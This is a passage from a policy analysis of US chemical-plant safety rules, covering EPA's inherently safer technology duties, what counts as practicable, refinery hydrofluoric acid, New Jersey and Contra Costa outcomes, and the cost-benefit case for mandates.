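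The dangerous chemicals remain close to many people. DHS estimates that, as of 2025, more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals. That figure does not predict how many people an attack could harm, because a fire may affect only the site, a leak like the one feared at Blue Plains could spread well beyond two miles, and thieves can take a chemical anywhere.

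GAO also wanted to analyse the inspection and enforcement records from before the lapse, but judged them too unreliable to use because CISA no longer kept them in a way that reasonably ensured their quality. Without reliable records, researchers lack some of the best evidence on whether sixteen years of CFATS made the plants safer.

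## Degrees of compulsion and the test of practicability

Under CFATS, an operator could keep any chemical that it guarded well enough. People who wanted the law to go further usually asked for a "mandate", a word that covers several different duties. A law can require operators to study safer designs, explain why they turned one down, adopt one where it is practicable, or stop using a substance. An operator that only has to study its options still makes the final decision, which a ban would take away. Between these extremes, the force of a law depends mostly on what counts as practicable and who has to prove it.

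### From study to ban

New Jersey's 2005 order required 43 chemical plants to assess inherently safer designs. A plant could comply by doing the assessment properly, even if it then changed nothing. EPA's 2017 accident rule went slightly further, because manufacturers would also have had to record whether any inherently safer design they found was practicable, though without having to adopt it.

When EPA brought the duty back in 2024, it set out what a study involves. The study team must include at least one person who works in the process. The team works down the order of controls, starting with inherently safer designs, and documents what it considered. EPA expects it to look only at substitutes that the industry already knows and has used safely. When one commenter objected that plants have little information about processes they do not run, EPA replied that plants could hire engineering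 firms or consultants.

EPA has changed its position on whether studies alone improve safety. In 2024, it pointed to New Jersey and to Contra Costa County in California, where rules on inherently safer technology had led some plants to adopt it. Two years later, EPA said that requiring a practicability study without requiring plants to act on it was a paperwork burden that would probably not improve safety. Each view may be right about different plants. A study can help managers who have never looked for alternatives, but it will do little where managers have already rejected them.

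A duty to justify requires the operator to give reasons for rejecting a recommended measure. The 2024 rule imposes this duty for recommendations about natural hazards, power cuts and the siting of equipment, but not for safer designs. If managers reject a flood barrier recommended by the plant's own team, they must list the recommendation in the plan they file with EPA and choose one of four standard reasons. One commenter wanted a written explanation as well, but EPA thought such explanations would vary too much to be useful. Another complained that local people would learn almost nothing from the standard reasons.

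Some commenters also warned that teams would recommend less to have less to report. EPA answered that leaving hazards unaddressed for fear of public scrutiny would not be reasonable judgement. That is true, but an inspector would struggle to prove that a team had left out a recommendation on purpose. Any duty that begins only once a team has written something down has the same weakness.

A duty to implement requires the operator to change something. European machinery law imposes this duty on designers, who must comply before selling a machine, while changes are still cheap. The House bill of 2009 would have imposed it mostly on plants that were already running.

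A ban leaves the operator no choice, though it can allow time to adjust. In December 2024, EPA issued a rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act that prohibits various uses of trichloroethylene, a solvent that companies also use to make refrigerants. The rule lets producers of one refrigerant reduce their use of the solvent in steps, starting with a cut to 75% of an earlier level. EPA has since proposed delaying the first cut and several of the prohibitions, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Additional Compliance Extensions for TCE Rule Amid Broader Reconsideration Effort*. One reason is that companies now ship by-products containing the solvent between plants by rail. Without the delay, they might have to burn these by-products, and there may not be enough incinerators.

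Courts can also overturn restrictions of this kind. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, another solvent, for errors of law and too little evidence. Among other things, the court rejected how EPA had treated workers' protective equipment when assessing the risk. This matters for any ban because many hazardous substances look acceptable if the regulator assumes that all the protection around them works.

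An inspector can quickly confirm that a company has completed a study or stopped using a banned solvent. A duty to implement is harder to enforce, because the inspector has to decide whether the company's engineers are right that a change would not work at their plant, which they know far better than the inspector does.

### What the 2024 rule requires

The RMP rule divides chemical processes into three levels of increasing strictness, and its safer-technology requirements apply only to the strictest, Program 3. Every refinery and chemical manufacturer at that level must assess safer technology. Reilly (2026), in *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*, puts the number of existing plants at about 1,500.

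A smaller group of sites must also judge whether the inherently safer designs they considered are practicable, and must then implement at least one safety measure. A site belongs to this group if any of three things is true:

- It is within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant with a regulated process.
- It is a refinery that uses hydrofluoric acid to make petrol.
- It has had a reportable accident since its last hazard analysis.

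EPA counted 662 sites that met at least one of these conditions in 2023. The table compares the 2024 duties with the 2017 duties and with the changes EPA proposed in February 2026.

| Duty | 2017 rule | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess safer technology | Paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturers | Petroleum and chemical manufacturers | New processes only, in any industry |
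| Judge whether inherently safer designs are practicable | The same manufacturers | 662 sites | No one |
| Implement at least one measure | No one | The same 662 sites | No one |

Commenters criticized the one-mile condition from both sides. Some told EPA that a severe release can travel much further than a mile, and that an isolated refinery has just as much reason to look for safer methods. Others objected to measuring from the fence, since a process may be hundreds of yards inside it. In 2026, EPA accepted that people living near clusters of these plants had experienced more frequent accidents. But it knew of no accident at one clustered plant that had caused a release at its neighbour, and it now considers the condition an undue burden.

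The 662 sites do not have to adopt an inherently safer design. Under the 2024 text, the operator must "implement at least one passive measure", an inherently safer design, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces risk at least as much as a passive one. The order of preference applies only to what the team considers, not to what the operator implements, so a company that has found a safer design practicable can choose a passive measure such as a wall instead.

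Operators that find no practicable passive measure must implement one active measure, such as an alarm. If no active measure is practicable either, they must implement one procedural measure, so a plant could in principle comply by introducing a new checklist.

An operator that rejects a passive or active measure must show, to the regulator's satisfaction, that the measure is not practicable, and it cannot rely solely on higher costs or lower profits. An operator must also document how it judged inherently safer designs, but it may reject one on cost alone. The rule therefore makes it harder to refuse a dike than to refuse to replace the chemical behind it, even though engineers recommend replacement over containment.

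The demand for proof is also ambiguous. Read literally, it covers every passive or active measure that the operator does not implement, so a company would have to adopt every practicable one. But the duty is to implement "at least one" measure, and EPA describes it the same way in its summary. A company that has implemented one could therefore reasonably argue that it need not explain why it did not implement another.

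EPA thought it had the legal power to go further. The Clean Air Act authorises "reasonable regulations" to prevent accidental releases "to the greatest extent practicable", and mentions design and equipment among the things EPA may regulate. EPA also quoted a 1989 Senate report, which called measures that entirely eliminate a hazard "the most preferred". Some commenters argued that the Act gave EPA no power over plant design. In 2024, EPA maintained that it could require operators to adopt safer technology, but that owners were usually best placed to judge what would work at their sites. It expected most of them to choose an inherently safer design only when its net cost was lower than that of a passive measure.

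### What "practicable" can mean

A legislator who wants operators to adopt safer designs "where practicable" can choose among several tests. The strictest requires any change that is technically possible. Another requires only changes the company can afford. A third compares the cost with the benefit. British safety law favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison does, because an employer may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

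Suppose a plant could replace a toxic chemical for $40 million, and analysts expect the change to prevent $30 million of accident losses over the plant's life. The change is technically possible, and the company, which earns $200 million a year, can afford it. It fails an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs $10 million more than it saves. Under the British rule, the company would probably still have to make the change, since a cost of 1.3 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the cost were $400 million, more than thirteen times the benefit, the company could probably refuse. The law sets no fixed ratio, so operators and inspectors can disagree about a wide range of cases in between.

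Each test has a weakness. A test of technical possibility could force a company to spend heavily to remove a trivial danger. A test of affordability requires less of a struggling company than of a rich one, although their neighbours may face the same danger. The plant at Bhopal was losing money, so this test might have required less of it than of a profitable competitor. Comparing cost with benefit treats both kinds of company alike, but it depends on an estimate of how likely a disaster is, and operators have a reason to make that estimate low. The British rule partly offsets such errors, so an operator that understates the benefit by a third will still have to adopt many of the measures it should.

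EPA's definition does not match any of these tests. A design is practicable if it has the "capability of being successfully accomplished within a reasonable time", taking into account environmental, legal, social, technological and economic factors. EPA did not say how to weight these factors, so two companies could study the same change and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the rule. People who tried to build a single index of inherent safety faced the same problem.

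The final definition also lists transferred risks among the things operators should consider, which the version proposed in 2022 did not. A company weighing a switch like the one at Blue Plains could count the extra chlorine at bleach factories against it. This makes the comparison more complete, but it also gives a reluctant company another reason to refuse. No one has to check how large the transferred risk is unless the regulator asks.

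EPA also objected in 2026 that the safest design may depend on whether the team is worried about equipment failure, natural disasters, human error or deliberate harm. A design that is practicable against one of these dangers may not reduce total risk the most. Langerman's bromine cylinders, which were safer against leaks but easier to steal, are an example of this conflict. These studies therefore require judgement, but so does the ordinary hazard analysis that EPA has required since the 1990s.

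The word "practicable" also limits EPA itself, because it appears in the Clean Air Act, but the Act has left room for three administrations to pursue different policies. In 2019, the agency repealed the duty to assess and other provisions because it no longer considered them "reasonable or practicable", according to Beveridge & Diamond. In 2024, EPA cited the same part of the Act as authority for a duty to implement. In 2026, EPA argues that pursuing badly run plants one at a time would be "more practicable" than imposing duties on whole industries.

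### Hydrofluoric acid at refineries

Refineries make some high-octane petrol by alkylation, a process that uses a strong acid to join small molecules into larger ones. In 2024, EPA counted 45 facilities that used hydrofluoric acid for this, out of 163 regulated sites in the petroleum sector. The agency describes the acid as lethal at 30 parts per million. It singled out these refineries mainly because recent explosions, fires and other releases could have let the acid escape. It could also point to refineries that have successfully used sulphuric acid, ionic liquids or solid catalysts instead.

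Several commenters wanted a ban or a compulsory switch wherever one was feasible. One cited a 2022 report by the federal Chemical Safety Board to support eliminating the acid from the remaining units. An opposing commenter told EPA that no one living near a refinery had ever suffered life-threatening injuries from an accident with the acid, and credited the industry's layers of protection and its own standard for these units. EPA replied that the standard helps refineries manage the hazard but does not remove it, though the agency still declined to order a switch.

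A refinery applying the 2024 rule would first assess its options, starting with replacing the acid and then smaller inherent changes such as keeping less of it on site. The list might then include passive measures such as a blast wall, active measures such as better acid detectors, and procedural measures such as a stricter checklist for starting up the unit.

The refinery would then judge whether replacing the acid was practicable. Other refineries have done it, so the technology exists. EPA found cost estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a unit. The managers could conclude that replacement was too expensive and record their reasoning. They could also conclude that it was practicable and still not do it.

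Finally, the refinery would have to implement some measure. If a blast wall cost a hypothetical $10 million, even the cheapest replacement would have to save more than $40 million elsewhere, for example in running costs, to be the cheaper way to comply. Most managers would build the wall, which would fulfill the refinery's duty but leave the acid on site.

Under a stricter test, the answer would depend on how likely a large release is. Suppose a large release would do $20 billion of harm and a converted unit would run for 30 years, and ignore that companies value later savings less than immediate ones. A $50 million conversion would then be worth its cost if the yearly chance of a large release were more than about 1 in 12,000. For a $900 million conversion, the chance would have to be more than about 1 in 670. If "grossly disproportionate" meant a cost more than three times the benefit,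 the refinery would have to convert if the yearly chance were at least about 1 in 36,000 for the $50 million project, or 1 in 2,000 for the $900 million one.

A regulator cannot tell from past accidents which side of these lines a refinery is on. If 45 refineries ran for 30 years, each with a 1 in 670 chance of a large release every year, there would still be about a 13% chance that none had one. A clean record is good evidence against very high risks, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a $900 million conversion is worthwhile.

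EPA nevertheless relied on accident records when it proposed dropping the special duties for these refineries. It found that facilities using hydrofluoric acid, across all industries, averaged 0.032 accidents a year, fewer than those using phosgene or hydrogen sulphide. Refineries that use the acid for alkylation did worse than average, with 1.42 accidents each over ten years and about $32 million of damage per site. But six of the 43 refineries accounted for 89% of that damage, and EPA tentatively concluded that most of the others were managing the risk well.

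Those figures are weak evidence of the acid's own risk. EPA also gives a rate of 0.09 accidents per process at the same refineries, which implies about sixteen processes at each, most of which do not use the acid. The averages also combine frequent small accidents with rare large ones, and the case for replacing the acid is mainly about the large ones.

### The proposal of 2026

The only duty left under the proposal, to assess new processes, would apply at both new and existing sites. It would begin three years after the final rule took effect. EPA has asked for comments on what should count as new.

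National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) traces this approach to EPA's long-held view that companies can best analyse safer technology while they are designing a process. Engineers do have the most options at that stage, but a duty confined to new processes does not address existing hazards, and chemical plants can run for decades. It could even discourage refineries from replacing their hydrofluoric acid units, because they would probably have to assess the new process but would not have to assess anything if they kept the acid.

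For existing plants, EPA would rely on inspections and enforcement. If it found that a plant had a poor prevention programme, it could ask a court to order safety measures, which might include safer technology. Such an order can fit the plant better than a general rule, and well-run sites avoid the expense. The damage figures for refineries offer some support for targeting individual plants, because six sites caused most of the losses. However, EPA could identify those six only after their accidents. Inspectors who wait for an accident before they look closely may be too late at a plant where the first serious release would be a disaster.

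The 2024 rule is still law, but no one has yet had to carry out its duties on safer technology. States and industry groups challenged it in court, according to Beveridge & Diamond, and in 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule. EPA then extended the comment period on its proposal to 11 May 2026, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). On 24 September, Earthjustice was still describing the changes as a proposal and urging EPA to abandon them, in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Unless EPA finishes its new rule or postpones the deadline before 10 May 2027, refineries and chemical plants will have to comply with the 2024 duties from that date.

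## What happened where hazard reduction was required or left voluntary

No American plant has yet had to comply with a federal requirement on safer technology, so the evidence about such requirements comes from state and local ones. New Jersey has required companies to study safer designs since 2005. Contra Costa County, an industrial area on San Francisco Bay, has required refineries and chemical plants to consider them since 1999. Elsewhere, some plants have changed their processes without such a requirement. It is hard to tell what caused any improvement, because plants were not randomly assigned to these groups and both the state and the county added their rules to older safety programmes.

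### New Jersey's reviews

New Jersey's 2005 order required only chemical plants to review safer designs. In 2008 the state extended this duty to every site in its programme for the most hazardous substances, which brought in waterworks, refineries, power stations and food plants that use ammonia for refrigeration. Each site must judge whether safer designs are feasible and update its report at least every five years, but it does not have to adopt any of the designs.

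The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010) covers 85 reports from the first round, in which 41 sites, about half, had adopted or scheduled 143 measures. Between 2016 and mid-2021, 37 of 91 sites reported another 118 measures, according to the department's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022).

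| Sites adopting or scheduling at least one measure | First round, to January 2010 | 2016 to mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 18 of 41 | 16 of 27 |
| Water and wastewater | 7 of 13 | 2 of 9 |
| Food refrigeration | 9 of 14 | 5 of 16 |
| Refineries | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Power stations | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Other | 4 of 7 | 12 of 34 |
| All sites | 41 of 85 | 37 of 91 |
| Sites that stopped using a listed substance | 2 | 0 |

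Few of the measures the state describes reduced a hazard. The clearest reductions came in the first round. Two water plants replaced chlorine gas with bleach and left the programme. One chemical plant stopped storing acetylene in bulk and began making it on site, and another planned to cut its chlorine stock in the same way. But companies also reported leak detectors, warning labels, a training simulator and revised procedures as inherently safer technology. The chemical plants' measures even included closed-circuit television, a security measure by any ordinary definition. The state counts each of these as one measure, so a new label counts as much as removing a chlorine store.

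The drop from two eliminations to none could have happened even if the reviews were still working. A site that gives up its listed substance can leave the programme and stop reporting, so later rounds cover mostly sites that have kept theirs. Most of the later reports also covered a site's second or third review, by which time managers had probably made the easiest changes.

Sites that rejected a safer design mostly cited cost. One refinery identified sulphuric acid and a less volatile form of hydrofluoric acid as possible replacements for the acid it used, but called both too expensive. Food plants objected to the cost of replacing an entire ammonia system with a carbon dioxide one, and some added that carbon dioxide runs at higher pressure and can suffocate people. They rejected other refrigerants because those damage the ozone layer or the climate. Several chemical plants reported that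 their process had no feasible alternative and that they had already cut their stocks as far as they could.

These reports are reasonable evidence that requiring sites to do a review leads to some changes, mostly small ones. They cannot show how many of these changes managers would have made anyway, because every site in the programme had to do a review, which left the state with no comparison group. The summaries also leave out the number of accidents and the tonnage of chemicals removed, which would best show whether people living nearby became safer.

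### Contra Costa County before and after 1999

Contra Costa County adopted its Industrial Safety Ordinance after a series of serious accidents. In *Written Testimony of Randall L. Sawyer*, the head of the county's hazardous materials programmes told a Senate subcommittee that about one accident a year in the 1990s killed workers or had a major impact on the community (Sawyer, 2010). In 1993 a tank car overheated and released several tons of sulphur trioxide, which formed a cloud of sulphuric acid, and more than 20,000 people sought medical attention. The ordinance took effect in January 1999. A month later, before operators had to submit their first safety plans, a flash fire killed four refinery workers.

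The ordinance requires operators to consider inherently safer systems for new processes and when they respond to hazards found in a safety review. County engineers then check the work. Sawyer described audits with 430 questions, which could take five engineers four weeks at one refinery.

Contra Costa Health's *Major Accidents at Chemical/Refinery Plants* lists 72 accidents from 1992 to 2025. The county's totals rise sharply after the ordinance and then fall:

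| Period | Accidents listed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 1999–2008 | 44 | 4.4 |
| 2009–2018 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 2019–2025 | 6 | 0.9 |

Much of the rise probably comes from a change in what the county counted. All the earlier entries describe serious accidents, but from 1999 the list also includes smoky flares and brief releases that hurt nobody. An incident now counts as major if, among other things, it reaches one of the top two levels of the county's warning system, according to Contra Costa Health's *Industrial Safety Ordinance*. A cautious operator can therefore add to the total. In March 2006, for example, a refinery sounded the sirens for a plume that lasted less than 15 minutes, and inspectors with hand-held monitors found no sulphur dioxide or hydrogen sulphide.

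Sawyer avoided this problem by comparing only accidents of the highest severity, which cause a death, serious injuries or major damage. The county had nine of these from May 1992 to February 1999, but the sites under the ordinance had none from 2000 to 2009. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The county acted after a bad run, so the underlying rate may have been less than one a year. But even if the average was one every two years, the probability of ten years without one would be under 1%.

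Sawyer told the subcommittee in June 2010 that accidents had declined "to almost nothing". The county's refineries had four more major accidents before the end of that year. Then, in August 2012, a corroded pipe at Chevron's Richmond refinery leaked hot liquid, which partly vaporised into a large cloud and caught fire. The cloud engulfed nineteen employees, who narrowly escaped, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to the federal Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary Contra Costa County (Chevron R06)*. The refinery was subject to Richmond's own ordinance, which closely follows the county's.

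The CSB found a serious gap in how the city and county oversaw this kind of corrosion. In its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, it urged the county to require refineries to document their analysis of safer systems and to use the hierarchy of controls "to the greatest extent feasible". The county amended its ordinance in 2014. Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2022) concluded that the severity of accidents had declined since 1999 "with a few minor irregularities". That is hard to reconcile with the 2012 fire, which sent more people for treatment than any other accident on the county's list except the 1993 release.

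Several other changes could explain the improvement. The same plants are also subject to a workplace safety programme, EPA's RMP rule and California's own accident programme, all of which the county describes as very similar to the ordinance. California adopted a stricter version of the EPA rule in 1997, and the first plans under the federal rule were due in June 1999, five months after the ordinance took effect. In 2001 the county also took over a new warning system of sirens and automated telephone calls, paid for by industry. Warnings can reduce the harm from a release by getting people indoors sooner, though they don't prevent releases.

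Even if the ordinance caused the improvement, safer design may have contributed little. The ordinance also required operators to investigate the root causes of accidents, look for conditions that lead to human error, and assess how staff cuts would affect safety. Operators' reports of "inherently safer systems" include passive, active and procedural controls as well as inherent ones. In the year to June 2021, Phillips 66's refinery at Rodeo reported 14 changes, four inherent, five passive and five active. Of the four inherent changes, two replaced chemicals and two removed equipment. The refinery at Martinez listed ten changes to procedures.

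The county's totals also depend heavily on a few plants. The Golden Eagle refinery, under several owners, had 15 of the 44 accidents listed from 1999 to 2008, including six in 2004. A new manager or a better maintenance budget there could have changed the trend for the whole county. Since 2019, three of the six listed accidents have happened at the Martinez refinery, including a fire in February 2025 that burned for three days and closed the plant for months. JEM Advisors' *Incident Investigation and Root Cause Analysis Draft Final Report* (2025), which the county commissioned, records that medical staff examined six workers and that none needed hospital treatment. In February 2026 the refinery's owner agreed to a $10 million penalty for violations between 2020 and 2024 (Bay Area Air District, 2026). This concentration of accidents somewhat supports EPA's preference for pursuing individual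 plants, although county engineers were already auditing the Martinez refinery.

The ordinance is fairly cheap for the county to run. In the 2020–21 financial year, the county charged operators $575,404 in fees and spent about 2,700 hours of staff time on the programme. Those figures do not include what operators spent on studies and new equipment, which is probably far more.

### California's refineries after 2017

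In October 2017 California brought in statewide refinery rules based on the Contra Costa ordinance. As a rough comparison, the county's accident list has 11 accidents at its petroleum refineries in the eight years before the state rules and five in the eight years after.

That drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if each of the sixteen accidents had been equally likely to happen in either period, there would have been about a one in ten chance of five or fewer happening in the second. Two of the county's four petroleum refineries also later stopped processing petroleum and so left the state programme, according to Contra Costa Health's *CalARP Program 4 (for petroleum refineries)*. Fewer refineries should have fewer accidents even if none becomes safer.

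One of the converted refineries, the former Golden Eagle plant, now makes renewable diesel. In November 2023 a furnace tube there ruptured, and the fuel it released caught fire in the furnace and burned 80% of an operator's body. Renewable diesel has advantages over petroleum, but the plant still has to heat large amounts of flammable liquid.

The rules are still changing. In September 2024, Contra Costa extended its ordinance to sites that keep flammable liquids in very large tanks (Contra Costa Health, *Contra Costa Board of Supervisors Expands Industrial Safety Ordinance*, 2024). CSB (2025) objected to California's plan to revise its definition of a "major change" at a plant. The county's ordinance requires operators to review safer systems when they make certain major changes, so a definition like this can determine how often they look for a safer design.

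### Plants that changed without a design duty

Companies also reduce hazards when no law requires them to change their designs. The best-known example is water treatment. Most utilities in the survey Hawkins cited had stopped using chlorine gas by 2009, and a fifth of the rest planned to switch within one or two years. In New Jersey, where water plants had to study whether to switch, two of the 13 plants that reported in the first round (about 15%) replaced chlorine with bleach. The share among chlorine users was higher, because some of the 13 used ozone instead.

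The two rates are too similar, and the numbers too small, to show that New Jersey's duty made plants switch away from chlorine faster. Utilities also chose whether to answer the survey, and those that had switched may have been more likely to reply. Many of the plants that found switching easy had probably done so before either count began. The New Jersey plants that kept chlorine had identified alternatives, but by the later round many reported that the common ones worked less well or caused other problems.

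Cost and existing plans also affect which plants switch. The capital costs GAO found at wastewater plants varied enough that the same switch could be routine for one utility and a major project for another. Blue Plains already had a replacement planned, and the project improved both security and safety. A company weighing the cost against the security benefits alone might have rejected the project.

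Before Contra Costa County adopted its ordinance, a 1986 state law required sites with more than a threshold amount of certain highly toxic chemicals to write and follow a prevention plan. A company could avoid this requirement by staying below the threshold, much as companies later did under CFATS. Sawyer reported that the amount of these chemicals in the county fell by 46% in the early 1990s.

That figure probably overstates the fall. Sawyer compared the highest amount between 1990 and 1994 with the amount at the end of 1994, which would usually show a drop even if the stock had fluctuated with no overall decline. He also left out sulphuric acid. The 1993 cloud that led more than 20,000 people to seek medical attention came from oleum, sulphuric acid with extra sulphur trioxide dissolved in it. If the total excluded oleum too, it missed one of the county's most dangerous materials.

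### What EPA expects to save

In its February 2026 proposal, EPA estimated how much companies would save if it dropped the 2024 duties. The table gives its annual figures in 2022 dollars, spread over ten years at a 3% discount rate, so later savings count slightly less than earlier ones. The last column divides each saving by the number of sites subject to the duty.

| Duty | Annual saving | Sites | Average per site |
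|---|---|---|---|
| Implement at least one measure | $168.7 million | 662 | about $255,000 |
| Judge whether safer designs are practicable | $27.0 million | 662 | about $41,000 |
| Carry out the initial evaluation | $18.5 million | about 1,500 | about $12,000 |

Together, the three duties account for $214.2 million a year, more than 85% of the savings EPA expects from its proposal. The new duty to evaluate new processes would cost companies $8.8 million a year, offsetting almost half of the saving on initial evaluations. The results barely change with a 7% discount rate.

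These figures are forecasts, and EPA has asked whether any companies have already spent money preparing. They also do not measure the cost of removing hazards, because a site could comply by building a wall instead. Estimates for converting refinery units suggest that requiring sites to replace dangerous chemicals could cost far more.

The initial evaluation costs about a twentieth as much per site as implementation. Requiring the evaluation could therefore be worthwhile even if only a few plants made a substantial change as a result, as happened in New Jersey.

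EPA's summary of costs and benefits put no dollar value on the safety that might be lost, although the agency asked for comments on its assumption that cheaper options bring smaller benefits. Without that value, the savings cannot show whether dropping the duties is a good decision. If a large toxic release would do $20 billion of harm, the invented figure used earlier for a refinery, the three duties together would pay for themselves by preventing one such release nationwide every 93 years, but nobody knows whether they would prevent even that many.

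### Why the fall in accidents does not settle the question

EPA also points out that reportable accidents fell 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Random variation could explain only a small part of that drop. If the average were 147 accidents a year, most years would have between about 122 and 172, and a year with 81 would be extremely rare.

The federal duty on safer design cannot have caused the fall in accidents, because no company had to comply with it in those years. Accidents can therefore become much less common without a national design duty, but such a duty might still prevent more of them. If safer designs had prevented a fifth of the 81 accidents in 2023, for example, there would have been about 65, and the trend would have looked much the same apart from a steeper drop at the end.

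State and local rules also complicate the comparison. Throughout the period, New Jersey and Contra Costa required plants to consider safer designs, and California began requiring this of its refineries in late 2017. The effect of these rules can't be isolated from a national total. To estimate it, researchers would have to compare accident rates at the covered plants with rates at similar plants elsewhere, and allow for closures and changes in output.

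A total count of accidents also gives a small leak the same weight as a disaster, as EPA's accident averages for hydrofluoric acid do. A rule that prevented only a single catastrophe would hardly change the annual count, while better maintenance could prevent dozens of minor leaks without reducing the largest possible release.

### Attacks and other unmeasured effects

No study has measured how many attacks either approach prevented. New Jersey's environmental department argued in 2010 that converting to safer chemicals, where feasible, could make most of its sites less attractive to terrorists. That is plausible, but the department inferred it from the size of the hazard and had no evidence about attackers' choices. To test it, researchers would need to know which plants attackers had considered and why they rejected some. Even researchers with access to secret intelligence would have few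 cases to compare.

Researchers have not measured the national effect of moving hazards elsewhere either. New Jersey counted the two water plants that switched to bleach as successes, but its summary does not include any extra chlorine at the factories that supplied the bleach. Contra Costa's charts of accidents at industrial sites leave out transport accidents, so a plant that replaced one large tank with frequent deliveries could improve the county's results even if the danger had only moved to the roads.

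An intruder does seem to have caused one major release in the county. On a weekend in 2008, someone apparently stole a brass valve from the bottom of a tank of toluene, a flammable solvent, at an unattended plant in Richmond. More than 3,000 gallons leaked, some of it into a ditch beside a residential neighbourhood, and the authorities told residents to stay indoors. The toluene did not catch fire. A guard might have stopped the thief, but a smaller tank would have limited the spill even without a guard.

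## The argument for requiring hazard reduction

The case for making operators reduce hazards rests on five claims:

1. Guards can fail or be defeated, and a capable attacker looks for the weakest site.
2. An operator does not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because it cannot pay more than it owns.
3. Practicable safer designs exist at some sites.
4. Companies will not adopt enough of these designs unprompted, because of habit, money already sunk in old plants, or ignorance.
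5. A regulator can require them without doing more harm than good.

Limited liability and inertia are separate reasons why a company might pass up a worthwhile change, so the argument could hold without one of them, but it needs the other three claims.

Senators and witnesses argued over all five at a June 2006 hearing, published in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Inherently Safer Technology in the Context of Chemical Site Security* (2009). Supporters of a design duty were already losing, as another Senate committee had voted one down 11 to 5 a week earlier. That committee had also adopted an amendment by Senator George Voinovich much like the clause that later ruled out a design mandate under CFATS.

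### Guards can fail

Senator Frank Lautenberg, who had introduced his first chemical security bill in 1999, told the hearing that no physical security system at a chemical plant was foolproof. *Inherently Safer Technology*, a law journal comment (Beebe, 2006), describes attacks that a fence would not stop. For example, an attacker could hit a storage tank from outside the site with a fifty-calibre rifle, which is accurate at up to 2,000 metres. P. J. Crowley, a former Air Force officer at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, pointed to graffiti on rail cars that carry hazardous chemicals, which shows that people can get close enough to put a bomb beside them.

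Accidents such as Bhopal show that safeguards fail, but there is much less evidence about attacks. Beebe found few attempted attacks on chemical plants worldwide, most of them in war zones such as Croatia in the 1990s. In the United States, the authorities arrested four people in 1997 over a plot to blow up a refinery, and two militia members in 1999 over a plot against a propane storage site holding 24 million gallons. The arrests in both cases came before any attack, so neither tested a site's guards.

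Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer, objected that the aim is safety and security, whether or not they come from inherently safer design. Aeroplanes can crash into buildings and high-speed trains can't, but nobody requires airlines to justify flying passengers who could go by train. Training, equipment and procedures have made flying very safe. This example is a good reply to the view that safeguards can never make a hazard acceptable. But airlines had millions of flights and many crashes to learn from, while regulators have hardly any attacks on chemical plants to study. Even in aviation, attackers got past the safeguards on four planes on 11 September 2001.

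Hendershot also listed three security problems that a safer process does not solve: theft, product contamination and damage to infrastructure such as communications. A plant that converts to a safer process will therefore usually still need guards. The weakness of guards is a reason to add safer design to security measures, but not to replace those measures.

### Guarding a hazard or shrinking it

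A simple example shows when reducing a hazard does more good than guarding it. Suppose a site stores enough toxic gas to kill 10,000 people, an estimate Beebe cites for a successful attack on a chemical plant. The other numbers are invented. An attempted attack has a 50% chance of success. Better guards would cut that chance to 10%, while storing less gas would leave it at 50% but cut the possible deaths to 500.

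If someone attempts an attack once every hundred years on average, the expected deaths per year are:

- with no change, 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50
- with better guards, 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10
- with a smaller stock, 0.01 × 0.5 × 500 = 2.5

The smaller stock does better because it divides the possible deaths by twenty, while the guards divide the chance of success by only five. To match it, the guards would have to stop all but 2.5% of attempts. If the operator could cut the stock only enough to lower possible deaths to 2,000, the two measures would be equally good.

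Nobody knows how often attackers will try. If they make *r* attempts a year, the expected annual deaths are 5,000*r* with no change, 1,000*r* with guards and 250*r* with the smaller stock. The smaller stock saves more lives whatever *r* is, so a regulator can rank the two measures without estimating the threat.

The regulator still needs to estimate how often attackers will try in order to decide whether the better measure is worth its price. Suppose the guards cost $1 million a year, the smaller stock costs $3 million, and society values preventing a death at $10 million. The smaller stock then costs an extra $2 million a year and prevents another 750*r* deaths, worth $7.5 billion × *r*. The extra spending is worthwhile only if attackers try more often than about once in 3,750 years. Between that rate and once in 40,000 years, the guards are the better choice. Two people who agree on every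 other number can therefore disagree about a mandate because one expects an attempt every 1,000 years and the other every 10,000.

These calculations assume that improving a site does not change how often attackers choose it. But Crowley warned the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that terrorists watch what defenders do and "consciously exploit vulnerabilities". The table covers 100 identical sites and an attacker who will make one attempt. It gives the expected deaths if the attacker picks a site at random, and if the attacker knows all 100 sites and picks the one where an attempt would kill the most people on average.

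| What the 100 sites do | Random choice | Deadliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All improve their guards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 shrink their stocks, 10 do nothing | 725 | 5,000 |
| 90 shrink their stocks, 10 improve their guards | 325 | 1,000 |
| All shrink their stocks | 250 | 250 |

If 90 sites convert and the other ten stay as they are, the well-informed attacker will choose one of the ten, so the conversions do not reduce expected deaths. This favours a rule for every site over voluntary action, but the rule could require either better guards or smaller stocks. A duty that applies only "where practicable" has a similar weakness. If ten sites cannot convert and improve their guards instead, the attacker will choose one of them, and the expected deaths are 1,000, the same as if all 100 sites had only improved their guards.

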